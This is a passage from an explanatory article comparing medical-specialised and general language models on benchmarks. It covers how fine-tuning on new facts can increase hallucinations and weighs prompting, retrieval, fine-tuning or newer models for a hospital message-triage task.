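| HuatuoGPT-o1 70B | Medical reasoning | 50.7% | 38.3% | 34.0% |
| OpenAI o3 | General reasoning | 78.0% | 64.0% | 68.0% |

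Medical training alone added little in this comparison, while training in medical reasoning produced the best open models on most of the question sets. A general model still beat them all by a wide margin. The model trained in medical reasoning did worse than plain Llama on MedARC-QA, but each set had only 100 questions, so the difference may be noise. Medical training helped Google's models more, with MedGemma 27B scoring 32.7% on the hard MedQA questions compared with 19.0% for Gemma 3 27B.

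Scores below chance need an explanation, because a model that knew no medicine could still match chance by guessing. One possible cause is the selection of questions with tempting wrong answers, and another is the format of the model's answers. In *Medmarks*, a large comparison of medical abilities, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) noticed that small and medically tuned models were more likely to ignore formatting instructions, even when their answers were right, so they had to write a more tolerant scoring program.

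This evaluation is more useful here than most because it also tested prompts. On the hard MedQA questions, Llama 3.3 70B scored 16.3% with the plain prompt and between 20.7% and 28.0% with five alternatives. HuatuoGPT-o1 70B scored 50.7% with the plain prompt. The gap is good evidence that changing the weights can raise scores more than ordinary prompts did.

Tuned models can also be more sensitive to how they are prompted. MedGemma 27B's score rose from 32.7% to 39.7% with three worked examples, but fell to 11.7% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and to 7.7% when it asked for a discussion among medical specialists.

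### Medical models that lose to their starting points

Developers make many medical models through continued pre-training, which means training a general model further on medical text such as research articles. Jeong and colleagues compared ten of these models with the general models they came from. They chose the best prompt for each model separately, from up to 110 combinations of format and worked examples, and counted only statistically significant differences as wins or losses.

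| Questions | Prompt | Medical model wins | Tie | Medical model loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | No examples | 9.0% | 56.2% | 34.8% |
| Medical knowledge | Three examples | 12.4% | 49.4% | 38.2% |
| Clinical notes | No examples | 28.0% | 36.0% | 36.0% |
| Clinical notes | Three examples | 26.7% | 16.7% | 56.7% |

When Jeong and colleagues used one prompt chosen to suit the medical model, instead of a separate prompt for each model, and ignored statistical uncertainty, medical training looked more beneficial than it was. Some of the gains that developers had credited to new weights were therefore effects of the prompt. The fair comparison was slow, though, because each combination took 5 to 15 minutes on two to four graphics cards, and a full search for one model on one set of questions took about 9 to 28 hours.

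Medical pre-training helped slightly more when the researchers then fine-tuned both models on each set of questions. The medical versions scored an average of 1.6% higher on medical knowledge but had no significant advantage on clinical notes.

These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones do better. Warner and colleagues tested 61 models, including six recent medical ones, and ranked them by win rate, which is roughly how often a model beats the others across many tests. MedGemma beat Gemma at both sizes, by 0.378 to 0.321 for the 4-billion-parameter version and 0.502 to 0.461 for the 27-billion-parameter one. It is unclear how much AntAngelMed, another of the medical models, improved on its base model, because the text reports a gain of 0.035 while a table implies 0.002. Baichuan-M3 scored slightly below its base model on questions with fixed answers (0.598 to 0.603) but above it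 on open-ended ones (0.568 to 0.516).

Medmarks weakens the objection but does not remove it, because it did not search for the best prompt for each model as Jeong and colleagues did. It also shows that a tuned model's advantage can be short-lived. Baichuan-M2 beat the general model it was built on, but a newer general model of similar size narrowly overtook it on the questions with fixed answers. The general models Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 had the highest win rates on both halves of the test.

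Other recent results depend on the base model's existing knowledge. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that UltraMedical, a medical version of Llama 3.1 8B, was worse than the original at understanding medical jargon and more overconfident about it. The paper found that training had overemphasised the parts of the network that respond to jargon rather than reorganising the model's knowledge.

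By contrast, *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues, 2026) reports large gains on German medical tests from training 7-billion-parameter models on German medical text. After this training, Qwen2.5 beat a general model more than three times its size about 3.5 times as often as before. It also became wordier and sometimes mixed languages. General models have probably been trained on far less medical text in German than in English, so the extra training had more to add.

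### New facts and false statements

A hospital might want to train a model on a new guideline so that the document no longer has to be in the model's context. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, found a danger in this kind of training. They asked Google's PaLM 2-S simple factual questions, collecting 170 answers to each question across ten prompts. They classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. They then fine-tuned the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts and tested it on other facts.

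The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Once it did learn them, it began to get other facts wrong. After prolonged training on unknown facts alone, it answered only 55.8% of the test questions that it had reliably answered before any fine-tuning. Stopping the training early kept this figure at 95.6%, but by then the model had learned few of the new facts. A simple formula fitted the results well:

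accuracy ≈ 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u,

where k and u are the known and unknown facts the model has learned, each as a share of the training set. If half the training set is unknown and the model learns all of it, accuracy is about 36.4%. If it learns only the known half, accuracy is about 40.6%.

Gekhman and colleagues conclude that models acquire most of their facts in pre-training, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches them to use those facts better. A modest round of fine-tuning may therefore be a poor way to add missing knowledge, which weakens a simple argument for retraining.

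Newer work confirms the danger and offers a partial remedy. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, trained small Qwen and Llama models on equal numbers of known and unknown facts. In their main experiment, accuracy on other known facts fell by about 15 points from its peak. They reduced the fall to about 2 points with self-distillation, which adds a second term to the loss:

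L = (error on the new examples) + λ × (distance from an earlier version's predictions).

The earlier version is a copy of the model that has learned how to answer the questions but has not yet seen the new facts. Keeping the model's predictions close to this copy's protected the old facts, and the model still learned almost as many new ones. LoRA, which many hospitals would probably use, protected the old facts much less.

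The damage came mainly from overlap between new and old facts. When Kaplan and colleagues taught a model that an invented city called "Bergadena" was in Greece, it began making mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When the invented places had random codes for names, the model forgot almost nothing, even after learning a million new facts. A revised guideline is full of familiar drugs and diseases, so training a model on one may be close to the worst case, though the researchers did not test medical facts.

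Another approach avoids teaching new facts. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, checked each claim in a set of training answers by asking the base model several questions about it, and deleted the claims it could not consistently recall. After training on the remaining text, Qwen3 4B wrote biographies in which 56.2% of the claims had support, compared with 36.0% after ordinary fine-tuning. But it declined to write 252 of the 500 biographies, up from 4, and the total number of supported claims fell by half. This kind of training can lead a model to leave out what it doesn't know, but it does not supply the missing knowledge.

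### Models that users cannot retrain

Fine-tuning requires access to the weights, or a company that will do the training for its customers. Savage and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that most leading providers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, did not offer DPO, but OpenAI had introduced it for GPT-4o in December 2024. Companies have offered supervised fine-tuning for some closed models for longer, as the studies with GPT-3 and GPT-4o show. But a company may not offer it for its newest model, and it can withdraw the base model behind a tuned one. The hospital would also have to send its training examples to the company.

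Open models avoid these problems, and 17 of the 35 studies that Patel and colleagues review used them. A hospital can train such a model on its own computers and keep patient records there, but the hospital usually has to start from a weaker model.

### One hospital task, four options

In one of their tests, Savage and colleagues had models decide whether a doctor or a medical assistant should answer each message from a patient. A physician sorted 2,400 messages by written criteria, and the researchers kept 1,800 after removing ambiguous messages and those that needed no reply. They used 1,600 to train and select models and 200 for the final test.

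| Option | Labelled messages needed | Main cost | What it can repair | If the hospital's rules change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better prompt | About 200 for the final test, and more to choose between prompts | Staff time to write and test the criteria | Missing or unclear instructions | Edit the prompt |
| Retrieval | The same | Preparing the documents and the search | Missing facts, such as which staff may renew which drugs | Replace the document |
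| Fine-tuning a small open model | About 1,800 | Labelling | Inconsistent use of criteria that are hard to put into words | Relabel messages and retrain |
| Newer general model | About 200 for the final test | Usage fees and a new round of testing | Weak reading or reasoning | Edit the prompt |

Computing is a small part of the cost of fine-tuning. For the urinary infection task, 1,000 training steps on one graphics card took about 20 minutes with supervised fine-tuning and 50 minutes with DPO. If message sorting takes as long, trying all four learning rates and three values of β that Savage and colleagues used, and training every version twice, would take about 23 hours. At $2 an hour, the price that Warner and colleagues assume for a faster card, this would cost under $50. By contrast, a physician labelling one message a minute would need 40 hours to label 2,400 messages.

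A newer model can be inexpensive to run. In Warner and colleagues' comparison, the best open model cost more per question than the cheapest leading commercial models because it wrote more than five times as much text as GPT-5.2. However, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 cost about ten times as much per question as the other commercial models.

The hospital should probably begin with a current general model and put its written criteria in the prompt. This needs the fewest labels, and the same test messages can be reused to test every other option. If the criteria fit on a page or two, the hospital doesn't need retrieval. Retrieval becomes worthwhile when the model's mistakes involve facts from a long or frequently revised document.

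Fine-tuning makes sense if the model has all the relevant facts and still sends messages to the wrong person. The results for Llama 3 8B suggest that the hospital should then budget for DPO, which raised the model's score from 0.58 to 0.74, after supervised fine-tuning had raised it only from 0.55 to 0.58. Savage and colleagues did not test a current general model with the criteria in its prompt, so it is unknown whether one would already exceed 0.74. The hospital can test this on 200 labelled messages before asking a physician to label the other 1,600.
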